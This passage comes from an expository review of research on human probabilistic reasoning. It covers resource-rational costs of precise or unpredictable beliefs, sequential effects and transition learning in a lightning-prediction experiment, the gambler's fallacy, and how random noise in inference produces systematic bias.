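where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". With λ = 1 the power is one half.

The person then starts from this flattened belief when the next outcome arrives, and flattens the result again. Each outcome therefore loses weight every time a new one comes in. The latest outcome has a weight of 1/(1+λ), the one before it 1/(1+λ)², and so on. These weights add up to 1/λ however long the sequence is, so the person never has more than 1/λ outcomes' worth of evidence. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimate is the benchmark formula with faded counts:

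estimate = (faded heads + 1) / (faded flips + 2)

With λ = 0.05, the latest flip has a weight of 0.95 and a flip seen ten flips earlier has a weight of 0.58. The weights add up to 20. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the faded count of heads averages 18 after a long run, and the average estimate is 19/22, or 0.864. Even after thousands of flips, the person's average estimate is the same as a Bayesian's after 18 heads in 20 flips.

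The estimate also keeps moving. Its standard deviation is about 0.043, so it often strays as low as 0.82 or as high as 0.91. When it stands at 0.864, another head raises it by only 0.004, while a tail lowers it by 0.039. After a long run, the update has the form

new estimate = 0.952 × old estimate + 0.043 × outcome + 0.004 × 0.5

This is a delta rule with a slight constant pull towards 0.5, like one of the two models that best described Norton's observers in the tilted-shapes task. The four researchers derive both the delta rule and the pull from the cost of precision instead of assuming them.

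The result depends on the person flattening the belief after every flip. Suppose she saw 900 heads in 1,000 flips, formed the Bayesian posterior and flattened it once at the end, again with λ = 0.05. Every flip would then count equally, at 95 percent of its weight, and her estimate would be 0.899. Forgetting therefore comes from repeated flattening, so the theory applies most naturally to people who revise their beliefs as they go.

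### When unpredictability is costly

The unpredictability cost depends on what the belief implies about the coin, not on how precise the belief is. The unpredictability of a single flip is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

H(p), the entropy in nats of a coin flip with probability p of heads, is 0.693 for a fair coin, 0.325 for a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and 0 for one that always lands the same way. The cost of a belief is the average of H(p) over the values of p that the person considers possible. The cost is therefore highest for a person who is certain that the coin is fair and zero for one who is certain that it always lands heads.

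The derivation is similar to the one for precision. The loss is now the average of log Q − log B + λH(p), which is smallest when

Q ∝ B × e^(−λH(p))

Each flip multiplies the belief by this factor again. After n flips with h heads, starting from a uniform prior, the belief is

Q ∝ p^h × (1−p)^(n−h) × e^(−nλH(p))

The number of flips appears in the unpredictability cost as well as in the evidence, so the cost grows as fast as the evidence, and the evidence never outweighs it. A prior that favoured predictable coins would enter the formula only once, so enough flips would outweigh it.

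As the sequence grows, the belief narrows around the value of p with the lowest total of misfit and cost. The misfit is the negative of the average log likelihood per flip. If x is the share of heads, the best value satisfies

p − x = λ × p(1−p) × log(p/(1−p))

The table shows the two quantities for λ = 0.5 and a coin that has landed heads 70 percent of the time.

| Value of p | Misfit per flip | λ × H(p) | Total |
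|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.305 | 0.916 |
| 0.81 | 0.646 | 0.243 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.099 | 1.034 |

The true value of 0.70 fits the flips best, but the estimate settles near 0.81, which fits almost as well and describes a more predictable coin. The formula contains only the counts of heads and tails, so the order of the flips does not affect the estimate.

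For a nearly fair coin and λ below 1, the estimate is about 1/(1−λ) times as far from 0.5 as the share of heads is. With λ = 0.5, a person who sees 52 percent heads estimates the probability of heads at about 0.54. The multiplier grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so the estimate must behave differently when λ is above 1.

### Why a fair coin can seem biased

Suppose exactly half the flips have been heads, and a person considers moving her estimate a small distance δ away from 0.5. The misfit rises by about 2δ² per flip. The unpredictability falls by about 2δ², which reduces the loss by about 2λδ². If λ is below 1, the move increases the total loss, so she stays at 0.5. If λ is above 1, the move reduces the total loss, so she moves away from 0.5 until the growing misfit would make any further move increase it.

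With λ = 1.2 and equal numbers of heads and tails, the belief has two equally high peaks, at about 0.74 and 0.26. Any surplus of heads or tails makes one peak higher. With one more head than tails, the peak at 0.74 is about three times as high as the other, and with five more it is about 200 times as high. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the benchmark is 0.505 and this person's estimate is about 0.75.

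She switches to the opposite belief only when the surplus passes through zero. The surplus is a random walk that moves up or down by one with each flip, and random walks often move far from zero and take a very long time to return. Such a walk spends on average 1/2 + 1/π, or 81.8 percent, of its time on its more frequent side, regardless of its length. A person who watches 10,000 flips of a fair coin will therefore believe in one direction of bias for about 8,200 of them on average. In about 41 percent of experiments, she would hold the same belief for more than nine tenths of the flips. Her belief feels consistent with the data because one side really has been ahead, but she infers a far larger bias than the evidence supports.

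The same sensitivity can mislead her about a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, tails still outnumber heads in about a quarter of 1,000-flip sequences. In those sequences, with λ = 1.2, she would believe that the coin lands tails about three times in four.

With a precision cost, the estimate for a fair coin drifts around 0.5, and a stronger cost makes it change direction more often. When λ = 1, the estimate never rises above 2/3, even after a long streak of heads, and one tail brings it below 0.5. When λ is at least 1, a belief that the coin favours one side lasts two flips on average.

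| | Bayesian benchmark | Precision cost | Unpredictability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for a biased coin | Approaches the true value | Too close to 0.5 | Too close to 0 or 1 |
| Long run | Settles | Keeps fluctuating | Settles on a wrong value |
| Memory | All flips count equally | Old flips fade, with a total weight of at most 1/λ | All flips count equally |
| Fair coin | Settles at 0.5 | Fluctuates around 0.5 | Settles at 0.5 if λ is below 1, otherwise stays for long periods at one of two biased values |

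### How far the evidence supports it

The four researchers suggest that the theory may help explain biases, but they do not claim that people follow these formulas exactly or that it fits human data better than its rivals. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* contains no new experiment. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues later tested the two costs with people who predicted the next outcome in a random sequence.

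Some older findings agree with one cost or the other. Models with fading counts had already described human inference fairly well. Experiments on decisions under risk had found that people treat probabilities as less extreme than they are, as the precision cost implies. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev found the opposite bias in people who learned about risks by sampling, whose choices gave too little weight to rare events. The unpredictability cost implies a bias in this direction, but small samples can also produce it. Someone who samples an option ten times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing an event that occurs 5 percent of the time.

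Neither cost alone can explain the reversal from underreaction to overreaction that Prat-Carrabin and Woodford found. With a precision cost, fading lowers the effective number of flips at every length, so people always underreact on average relative to the benchmark. The unpredictability cost always pushes the estimate further from 0.5 than the benchmark. Each cost might fit some individuals better, such as the conservative and the repulsive subjects in the ring task. But the hidden share changed in that task, and the formulas above assume that it stays constant.

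A mistaken belief that the coin may change would also lead a person to give old flips less and less weight, so it makes the same predictions as the precision cost. In their published reply to reviewers of *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, the researchers acknowledge that their precision-cost model makes exactly the same predictions as earlier models with fading counts. How well the model fits people's answers therefore cannot show whether people forget because of a cost or because of a mistaken belief. The researchers argue for the cost on the grounds that mistaken-belief accounts have to explain why people don't learn that the process is stable.

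### A cost for every pattern

A more general objection is that a theorist who can choose any cost can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, complain that the resource-rational approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Instead of a new cost for each task, they would use one kind of limit throughout psychology, a limit on how much information the mind can store or pass on.

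Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, shows how flexible such theories can be. He considers a person who minimises

D(Q, prior) − w × (average log likelihood) + m × (entropy of Q)

Here w is the weight on fitting the evidence, and m is a taste for certainty if positive or for uncertainty if negative. He proves that every pair of positive weights on the evidence and the prior, c and d in Grether's regression, minimises a loss of this form, with w = c/d and m = 1 − 1/d. A subject who gives the evidence 0.3 of its correct weight and the prior 0.6 is optimal if w = 0.5 and m = −0.67. A subject who gives the evidence 1.5 times its correct weight and the prior 1.2 times is optimal if w = 1.25 and m = 0.17. Because some loss function of this form fits any such pair of weights, finding one that makes a person optimal is no evidence that the person is minimising it.

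*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) instead puts the cost on moving away from the prior, and adds a direct benefit from believing particular things. Suppose two people each give a claim a probability of 0.5 and then see evidence that favours neither side, but one wants the claim to be true and the other wants it to be false. If each person's benefit rises by one unit as their probability for the answer they prefer goes from 0 to 1, and the cost of moving has a weight of 1, they end at 0.73 and 0.27. With a weight of 10, they end at 0.525 and 0.475. In simulations, the model produces polarisation and a form of confirmation bias, but the paper does not fit it to data.

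Changing the measure of distance has similar effects. In the model in *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023), a person who learns that some possibilities are false adopts the closest belief that rules them out. Suppose three possibilities have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the person learns that the third is false. If distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, she moves to 0.625 and 0.375, as a Bayesian would. If it is measured by ordinary geometric distance, she divides the missing 0.2 equally between the other two and moves to 0.6 and 0.4. The paper shows that the model still rules out some behaviour, since the person's conclusions from different events must not contradict one another in a circle.

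Bayesian explanations have the same weakness, because a theorist can choose the prior as freely as the cost. The complete class theorem implies that any set of choices is optimal for a Bayesian with some prior. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025) prove a similar result in *Inertial Updating with General Information* for people who receive statements such as "A is more likely than B". If a theorist may assume anything about how such statements arise, nearly every way of updating counts as Bayesian. The four researchers accept that a person with an unpredictability cost behaves like one who mistakenly believes that predictable processes are more common. But they argue that a cost predicts how behaviour changes between conditions, while a theory of mistaken beliefs must also specify how the beliefs change.

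This advantage depends on keeping the cost and λ the same across tasks. In a two-urn task, the precision cost flattens the prior and the evidence by the same power, so c and d should be equal. In Benjamin's pooled data, c and d were close in experiments with payment (0.38 and 0.43) but not across all experiments (0.20 and 0.60). The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of experiments, but a single precision cost does not easily explain the larger gap. It also cannot explain the participants in *Fooling Yourself*, who gave the prior too little weight and the evidence too much.

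Independent evidence that the cost exists would support the theory more than a good fit to the data. One reviewer of *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* called the argument for the unpredictability cost "hand-wavy", because unpredictability might increase neural activity without the brain trying to minimise it. The researchers replied that a person imagining how an unpredictable process might unfold has to imagine more possible sequences, which take longer to describe. They acknowledged that they had not shown how either this cost or the precision cost would arise in the brain. A limit on memory could also produce patterns like those of the precision cost. The model in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2024) assumes that remembering past states of mind is costly, and it also implies too much weight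 on recent news and a bias that never stops fluctuating.

Another reviewer proposed varying the reward for accuracy, because people should hold more precise beliefs when accuracy pays more. The researchers agreed that this would be worthwhile, but noted that in a prediction task a reward could also change how people turn a belief into a choice. Asking for estimates would reduce this problem, and the theory with a precision cost predicts how the estimates should change. If higher pay halved λ from 0.05 to 0.025, the average estimate for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 should rise from 0.864 to 0.881, and the standard deviation of the estimates should fall from 0.043 to 0.032. Since λ determines both the bias and the fluctuations, it would count against the theory if the bias shrank but the fluctuations did not.

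## Predicting the next outcome in a random sequence

The precision cost and the unpredictability cost imply different errors when someone watches a long sequence with a fixed probability. To compare them, Prat-Carrabin and colleagues designed a guessing game. On each trial, subjects pressed a key to choose the left or right lightning rod, and lightning then struck one. A correct guess charged a battery on the screen. A new trial began every 1.25 seconds, and subjects had one second to respond.

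The probability that lightning struck a given rod stayed the same throughout a block of trials. Each subject played ten blocks, presented as ten different towns. In each town, subjects watched 200 strikes and then predicted 200 more. The probabilities were multiples of 0.05 between 0.05 and 0.95. Twenty people took part, and the researchers excluded one who did not finish. They did not tell subjects how the computer chose the rod or pay them for correct guesses.

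After the first 200 strikes, a Bayesian who knew that the strikes were independent would change her estimate by less than 0.005 with each further strike. She would always choose the side she thought more likely.

### Matching and maximising

The subjects chose a side more often when lightning was more likely to strike it, but they did not always choose the likelier side. When lightning struck one side 55 percent of the time, they predicted that side on 60 percent of trials.

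Researchers have long compared such choices with probability matching, in which a person predicts each outcome as often as it occurs. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives an example with two buttons, one of which pays off 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70 percent of the time. Someone who matches presses it on 70 percent of trials and the other on 30 percent, and so wins 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, of the time. The loss from matching is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the better option pays off 75 percent of the time, and it is zero at 50 and 100 percent.

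The lightning subjects did better than matching. Except when the two sides were equally likely, they always chose the more likely side more often than its true probability, a pattern called over-matching. The gain could be tiny. In the 55 percent blocks, choosing the more likely side 60 percent of the time gives 51 percent correct guesses, compared with 50.5 percent for matching and 55 percent for always choosing the more likely side.

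People may match because they misunderstand the task. *Learning Patterns in Noise* (Schüür, Tam and Maloney, 2013) describes a 2010 study in which Green and colleagues led people to hold different beliefs about how the outcomes arose. Matching changed with these beliefs, and it would have been the best strategy if some of the mistaken ones had been true.

A choice between two rods also reveals less than a stated probability. A subject who picks the left rod 60 percent of the time may be sure that its probability is 0.55 and choose inconsistently, or her belief may wander above and below 0.5 while she always follows it. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues therefore modelled the choice separately from the belief:

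log odds of choosing a side = κ × log odds of the believed probability of that side

With κ = 1, the person chooses each side with the probability she assigns to it, and as κ grows she comes closer to always choosing the side she thinks likelier. A typical subject had a κ of about 2.8, so if she gave one side a probability of 0.7, she would choose it 91 percent of the time.

### The influence of recent outcomes

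To measure a sequential effect, Prat-Carrabin and colleagues took the share of trials on which subjects predicted one side, A, just after lightning had struck A, and subtracted the share on which they predicted A just after it had struck the other side, B. The strikes were independent, so the difference should be close to zero. It was positive at all 19 probabilities, which means that subjects predicted a side more often just after lightning had struck it. The effect was largest when the two sides were about equally likely to be struck.

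The same method isolates the influence of an older outcome when the later ones are the same. For the second-to-last strike, the researchers compared predictions after AA with predictions after BA, with the older strike written first. This effect was also mostly attractive, and significantly so at 13 of the 19 probabilities.

The effect of the third-to-last strike depended on the two strikes that followed it. Subjects predicted A more often after AAA than after BAA, and the difference was significant at seven probabilities. But they predicted A less often after ABA than after BBA, and this difference was significant at eight probabilities, all between 0.25 and 0.75.

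The evidence for this repulsion is weaker than the evidence for attraction to the last strike. One reviewer pointed out that the study had few subjects and made many comparisons, so some differences would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues replied by applying a stricter threshold that allows for the number of comparisons. Fewer results passed it, but most of the effects remained significant, and they said they were confident of the repulsion. An analysis that averaged each person's results first, instead of pooling all the responses, produced similar findings.

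A habit of pressing the same key twice could also produce sequential effects, because the last strike is often on the side the subject had just chosen. When the researchers added such a habit to their models, they estimated that subjects on average repeated their previous response on about a fifth of trials, regardless of their beliefs. The habit explained only a small part of the sequential effects, and adding it changed which cost fitted best for only 16 percent of subjects.

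### Learning what follows what

Someone who keeps only a fading count of As and Bs would be attracted to every recent outcome, including the A in ABA. To explain the repulsion, the researchers considered people who learn transition probabilities, the probabilities of A after an A and A after a B. In the lightning task these probabilities are equal, but the subjects did not know that.

Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene (2016), in *Human Inferences about Sequences*, had already argued that the brain constantly estimates transition probabilities, even for sequences with no pattern. They compared this idea with two simpler ones, in which people learn only how often each outcome occurs, or only how often an outcome repeats the one before it. The table shows the different probabilities the three ideas give, after seven outcomes, that the pattern continues, assuming a uniform prior and no forgetting.

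| What the person learns | After XXXXXXX, probability of X | After XYXYXYX, probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| How often X occurs | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| How often outcomes repeat | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| What follows X and what follows Y | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Someone who counts transitions sees X follow X six times in the repeating sequence. In the alternating sequence, she sees Y follow X only three times, because the other three transitions are from Y to X. She therefore expects both patterns to continue, but she is more confident that the repetition will.

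People's reactions show this asymmetry. In a 2002 experiment by Huettel and colleagues, people pressed one of two buttons to identify each item in a random sequence. They were slower when an item broke a streak of repetitions or alternations, and the delay grew faster with streak length for repetitions than for alternations. Motor habits cannot fully explain this. In a 1976 study by Squires and colleagues, people only listened to two tones, and an electrical brain response to surprising events also depended on the recent sequence. Meyniel and colleagues fitted the listening data best with a model that learns transition probabilities and gradually forgets, so that an outcome loses half its weight after about 11 more outcomes. It explained 77 percent of the variation, compared with 66 percent for a forgetting model that counts each tone and 35 percent for one that counts repetitions. In a later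 recording study, *Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans*, transition learning again best predicted brain responses about a quarter of a second and half a second after each item.

Wilder, Jones and Mozer's 2009 model instead assumes that people learn both how often each outcome occurs and how often outcomes repeat, and combine the two. Meyniel and colleagues object that this model needs an extra parameter to weight the two frequencies, whereas transition learning produces the asymmetry without one.

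Transition learning combined with forgetting explains the repulsion in the lightning task. Suppose a person counts pairs of successive outcomes, and each count loses a fifth of its weight with every new strike. When the latest strike is A, she predicts the next one from what followed earlier A's. In ABA, a B followed the earlier A, and this pair still has a weight of 0.8. BBA has no such pair, so she is more inclined to predict B after ABA than after BBA.

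The earlier A also forms a pair with the strike before it. That pair is sometimes AA, which makes another A seem more likely, but it is one strike older and has a weight of only 0.64. For a fair process, the two influences would cancel if she forgot nothing. Because she forgets, the more recent pair has more influence, and the result is a small repulsion.

### Which models reproduce the pattern

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues combined each cost with four assumptions about how many previous strikes a person thinks might affect the next one, from none to three. The table compares the resulting models with the subjects.

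| | Last strike | Second-to-last | Third-to-last, before AA | Third-to-last, before BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Attraction | Attraction | Attraction | Repulsion |
| Precision cost, one frequency | Attraction | Attraction | Attraction | Attraction |
| Precision cost, transition probabilities | Attraction | Attraction | Attraction | Repulsion at most probabilities |
| Unpredictability cost, one frequency | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
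| Unpredictability cost, transition probabilities | Attraction | Attraction or none | Attraction or none | Attraction or none |

With an unpredictability cost, the person forgets nothing, and her beliefs have nearly settled after 200 strikes. She can still show a sequential effect if she learns transition probabilities, because she settles on a false pattern. If A is the more common outcome, most of her predictions come after an A. Believing that A is very likely after an A therefore makes the world seem more predictable than believing that A is very likely after a B, so she ends up expecting A more strongly after an A. Her beliefs then depend only on the recent strikes she thinks matter, and she never shows repulsion.

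Only the precision cost with transition learning gives the right sign in every column. However, when the researchers fitted the models to all of each subject's choices, an unpredictability cost fitted best for 60 percent of subjects and a precision cost for 40 percent. Transition learning fitted best for 65 percent of subjects, and learning a single frequency fitted best for the rest. The subjects best described by the unpredictability cost also showed the repulsion, which a model with that cost cannot produce. A model with both costs did not resolve this, because for about two thirds of subjects it improved the fit too little to justify the extra parameter.

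The fitted costs seem to capture something stable about each person. When the researchers fitted the moderate and extreme probabilities separately, subjects with a high precision cost in one set tended to have a high one in the other (correlation 0.75). The correlation for the unpredictability cost was 0.47.

### The gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that an outcome becomes less likely after it has occurred several times in a row. The usual example is a roulette player who bets on black after a run of reds. Someone who believes in the law of small numbers expects even short sequences to be balanced, and so would commit the fallacy.

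Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy would also show the repulsion in the lightning task. After ABA there has been one more A than B, so B seems due, and after BBA, A seems due. But that person should be more inclined to predict B after AAA than after BAA, and the subjects did the opposite. Their predictions after runs resemble the hot-hand fallacy, in which people expect a streak to continue. Edwards also found that people followed runs in a similar task. Researchers who looked only at runs would therefore miss the repulsion, and those who looked only at ABA and BBA could mistake it for the gambler's fallacy.

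Earlier experiments found both fallacies. According to the literature that Prat-Carrabin and colleagues review, which one people show depends partly on how random they think the process is and whether the outcomes depend on human performance. The subjects in the lightning experiment did not know that the strikes were independent, so they had reason to look for patterns, whereas roulette players have usually heard that each spin is independent of the others.

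People also misjudge what randomness looks like. Ruma Falk asked people to rate how random various sequences of 21 items seemed, and they gave the highest ratings to sequences that alternated somewhat more than half the time. Transition learning could explain this: repetitions create stronger expectations than alternations, so a sequence with slightly fewer repetitions than chance would produce seems harder to predict. Someone who knows that a roulette wheel is random, and so expects it to alternate more than half the time, would bet on a change of colour after every spin. This might explain why the same person could follow streaks in one setting and bet against them in another, though Falk's subjects rated sequences and did not predict them.

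### A mistaken belief that the world changes

The main alternative to a cost-based explanation is that people reason well but wrongly assume that the probability can change. Yu and Cohen (2008) developed this explanation in *Sequential effects* for a task in which people had to tell a small "o" from a large "O" as quickly as possible. The letters came in random order, yet people responded faster when a letter continued a recent run of repetitions or alternations.

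Yu and Cohen compared two Bayesian observers that estimate the probability that the next letter repeats the last one. The first assumes that this probability is fixed, while the second assumes that on each trial it stays the same with probability α and otherwise jumps to a new random value. As the session goes on, the first observer's estimate settles and recent letters influence it less. The second observer keeps reacting to recent letters, because any run might mean that the probability has just changed. In the human data, which came from 13 blocks of 120 trials, the sequential effects were as strong in the last six blocks as in the first seven.

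With a uniform prior, the belief in change leads approximately to the update

new estimate = ⅔α × old estimate + ⅓α × outcome + (1 − α) × 0.5

where the outcome is 1 for a repetition and 0 for an alternation. This is a delta rule with a pull towards 0.5, the same form that the precision cost produces. The value of α that matched the human data was 0.77, so people would have to believe that the probability changed about once every four trials. This is an implausibly unstable world if people hold the belief consciously, but Yu and Cohen suggest that the tendency is automatic and useful outside the laboratory, where local patterns often do persist for a while.

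### What separates the two explanations

A precision cost and a belief that the probability can change both reduce the influence of old outcomes, so how well a model fits people's predictions cannot show which explanation is right. Meyniel and colleagues could not even distinguish exact Bayesian updating under a belief in change from forgetting at a fixed rate, because the two produce such similar expectations. Sequential effects persist throughout a session, which rules out a Bayesian with perfect memory who believes the probability is fixed, but is consistent with both explanations.

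The strongest argument against explaining sequential effects by a belief in change is that people should unlearn this belief when a process is stable. People adjust how fast they learn when a process does change, and some experiments suggest that they also learn how often it changes. But Schüür and colleagues cite evidence that sequential effects persist after more than 4,000 trials of an unchanging task. Slow learning could explain some of this persistence, because Yu and Cohen showed that an observer can work out the true rate of change from the outcomes alone, but their simulations ran for 5,000 outcomes. A simpler explanation is that precise beliefs take mental effort, which knowing that the process is stable would not reduce.

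Schüür and colleagues found evidence for the belief in change in an experiment with 25 people. Participants pressed a left or right button depending on where a cartoon character appeared, and both sides were equally likely. Before training, they responded faster when the side alternated than when it repeated. During training, the probability of a repetition changed on 18 percent of trials, and a message announced each change. The new probabilities were usually high for 12 participants and usually low for the other 13.

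After training, everyone returned to the original task. The participants who had trained with many alternations still responded faster to alternations, while those who had trained with many repetitions no longer did. Schüür and colleagues argue that fading memory alone cannot explain this, because the training was by then many trials in the past. People's beliefs about the process therefore influence sequential effects. However, both groups trained in a changing world and differed only in which values were common. A group trained in a stable world would have shown whether believing in change makes people forget faster.

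The slider experiments of Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people do not always assume the probability is changing, because participants who had not been told about the changes seemed to treat it as fixed. But estimating a probability with a slider is very different from quickly pressing a key, and quick key presses may depend less on conscious beliefs than considered estimates do.

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues propose showing people all the outcomes at once. The probability then has no time to change, so people who forget only because they expect change should become accurate Bayesians. People with a precision cost should still hold beliefs that are too vague. Urn experiments that showed people a whole sample at once did find beliefs that were too moderate, as a precision cost implies. But these results have several other explanations, including neglect of sample size, so they are weak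 evidence for a precision cost.

### Confidence in a learned probability

Confidence ratings can show whether people keep track of how much evidence they have, which a single running estimate cannot record. Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015), in *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, showed 18 people sequences of two sounds or two images. The transition probabilities changed abruptly several times in each session, and participants had to report these changes. Every 12 to 18 items, the sequence stopped, and participants estimated the probability of the next item and rated their confidence in that estimate.

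The researchers compared the answers with those of an ideal observer, whose confidence depends on how narrowly her belief is concentrated around one value. Both the participants' probabilities and their confidence rose and fell with the ideal observer's. Confidence grew with the number of items since the last apparent change and was lower just after the evidence had required a large revision. It was also, appropriately, higher for estimates near 0 or 1, which take less evidence to estimate precisely. Among estimates of similar size, confidence still followed the ideal observer's, so people did not base it on the estimate alone. People whose probabilities were more accurate also had more accurate confidence.

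A simple fading count would not produce all of this. After a long sequence its total weight is constant, so an observer who relies on it always acts as if she had seen the same number of items. Her confidence would fall after a change only as far as her estimate moved towards the middle. The participants seem instead to have judged how likely a recent change was and adjusted their confidence to match, as people who believe the probabilities can change should.

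This shows that people can reason about change when they know it happens, but not that they assume change when the probability is fixed, as it was in the lightning task. Confidence ratings in that task would test this more directly. If subjects believed in change, a run of surprising strikes should make them less confident than their new estimate alone would justify. If they forget only because precise beliefs take effort to maintain, their confidence should depend on the estimate and not on how surprising the latest strikes were.

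## Random error as a source of systematic bias

People often give different answers when they see the same evidence twice, as they did in the repeated sessions of the ring task. This random error may account for more of their mistakes than consistent biases do. It can also make their average answer wrong, even when each error is as likely to go one way as the other.

### How much human error is random

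Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, measured both kinds of error in a task much like drawing chips from urns. Participants saw 2 to 16 striped patterns, about three a second, and then chose which of two or three decks the patterns came from. In the two-deck version, one deck favoured stripes tilted 45 degrees to one side, and the other favoured the opposite tilt. A pattern tilted exactly 45 degrees moved the log odds by 1, slightly more than a chip from a 70/30 urn, and a vertical or horizontal pattern did not move them. The best strategy is to add up the evidence and choose the deck with the larger total.

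People can misjudge the tilt of a pattern, misjudge the evidence it provides or add that evidence up wrongly, or add it up correctly and then press the wrong key. Pressing the wrong key should be equally likely after 2 patterns and after 16, whereas errors of vision and inference build up with every pattern. The variability of people's choices rose almost in proportion to the number of patterns, so wrong key presses could not be its main cause.

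The researchers calculated that visual errors alone could explain people's choices only if their visual threshold were 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three, although the patterns were of the same kind. In a second experiment, participants sometimes heard a tone that meant they should judge only the last pattern, and their measured threshold was 2.4 degrees. When the researchers fitted all three sources of error together, inference accounted for 89 percent of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96 percent in the second. In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart found a similar gap in a related task. After they allowed for visual errors, the best possible strategy was right 87 percent of the time, while participants were right 77 percent of the time.

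Drugowitsch and colleagues separated consistent bias from random error in a third experiment by showing participants each sequence again later in the session, without telling them. Random error accounted for 67.5 percent of the excess variability with two decks and 63.2 percent with three. It made people lose nearly 30 percent of the information in each pattern. The remaining third, the consistent bias, came largely from giving too much weight to recent patterns and to patterns that were close to vertical or horizontal.

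These shares may not carry over to slower tasks. The participants had a third of a second per pattern, while someone drawing chips at her own pace has time to check her sums. The method also counts switching between strategies as random error, though the researchers looked for slow drifts and found none. They argue that people were close to the limit of their precision, because accuracy neither improved with practice nor fell with fatigue. But steady, moderate effort would produce the same result.

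*On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) describes a task with less to add up. The 24 subjects saw a line of 100 dots representing children in a courtyard seen from above. One child had thrown a ball, and the subjects saw where it landed and tried to circle the child who threw it. A ball that landed further from the line was a less reliable clue. The dots showed the prior, so subjects didn't have to learn or remember it.

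On average, the subjects' chance of circling the right child was 87 percent of the best possible. Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 models that combined different faults in people's reasoning. In the model that fit best, people misjudged the shape of the crowd, occasionally lapsed, and made random errors in their final belief or decision that grew with their uncertainty. Adding errors in seeing where the ball landed did not improve the fit.

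Both experiments found that vision matters little, but they differ in how precisely they locate the remaining noise. Each of Acerbi's trials used a single ball, so the researchers could not use the amount of evidence to separate inference from choice, and they leave open where the randomness arises. A later review, *Noise in Cognition* (2025), also concludes that most noise probably arises in mental computation, with the senses and the response contributing little.

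### Why random errors do not average out

For the 8 red and 4 blue chips from the 70/30 urns, the correct log odds are 3.39 and the correct probability is 0.967. If a person adds up the evidence with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds, half of her answers will be above 0.967 and half below. An upward error can raise her answer by at most 0.033, but a downward error can lower it much more, so her average answer will be about 0.93.

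Her median answer is still 0.967, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the median subject in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment answered about 70 percent to a similar problem.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, place the noise earlier, in memory. In their theory, people estimate the probability of an event by counting how often it happened among the occasions they remember. They misread each memory with a small probability d, which is the same whether or not the event happened.

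Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 5 of them snowy, and d is 0.1. On average she misses half a snowy day and counts 9.5 of the other 95 days as snowy, so she arrives at 14 days. In general,

average estimate = (1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

where P is the true share in memory. With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.14, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and 0.5 stays where it is. The misreading is symmetric, but there are many more non-snowy days to misread than snowy ones. The result is conservatism in a person who has no reluctance to give extreme answers and no mistaken prior.

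The same formula also accounts for why people's separate estimates for several mutually exclusive possibilities add up to more than their estimate for the whole group. In the theory, each estimate includes its own d, so with n possibilities the excess is (n − 1) × d, or 0.3 for four possibilities when d is 0.1. The theory also implies that estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 1 on average, and experiments have found that they do.

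Costello and Watts later applied the theory to urns. In their model, a person imagines samples from each urn and miscounts each chip with probability d. With d = 0.1, a 70/30 urn seems to her like a 66/34 urn. After seeing one red chip, she gives the mostly red urn a probability of 0.66, so her log odds are 78 percent of the correct value. This is close to the 70 percent average in Benjamin's review.

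The theory fits less well for larger samples and weaker signals. For 8 red and 4 blue chips, the same person answers 0.93. To answer 0.75, as people typically do, she would have to misread a third of the chips. She also underreacts to every chip, however weak the signal, so misreading alone does not produce the overreaction that Augenblick and colleagues found with nearly identical decks.

### Judgments in which the noise should cancel

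Many theories can make estimates less extreme, so Costello and Watts looked for a prediction that heuristics would have no reason to share. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

Each side of the equation has two terms, so the noise adds 2d to both sides. Suppose a day is cloudy with probability 0.6, cold with probability 0.5, both with probability 0.4, and at least one of the two with probability 0.7. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 0.58, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.66. Three of the four are wrong, but the two sides are still equal, at 1.08 each.

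In the first test, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between the two sides averaged 0.66 points. Yet people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49 percent of cases, rating a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts. Single judgments thus contained large errors, but these almost cancelled out on average.

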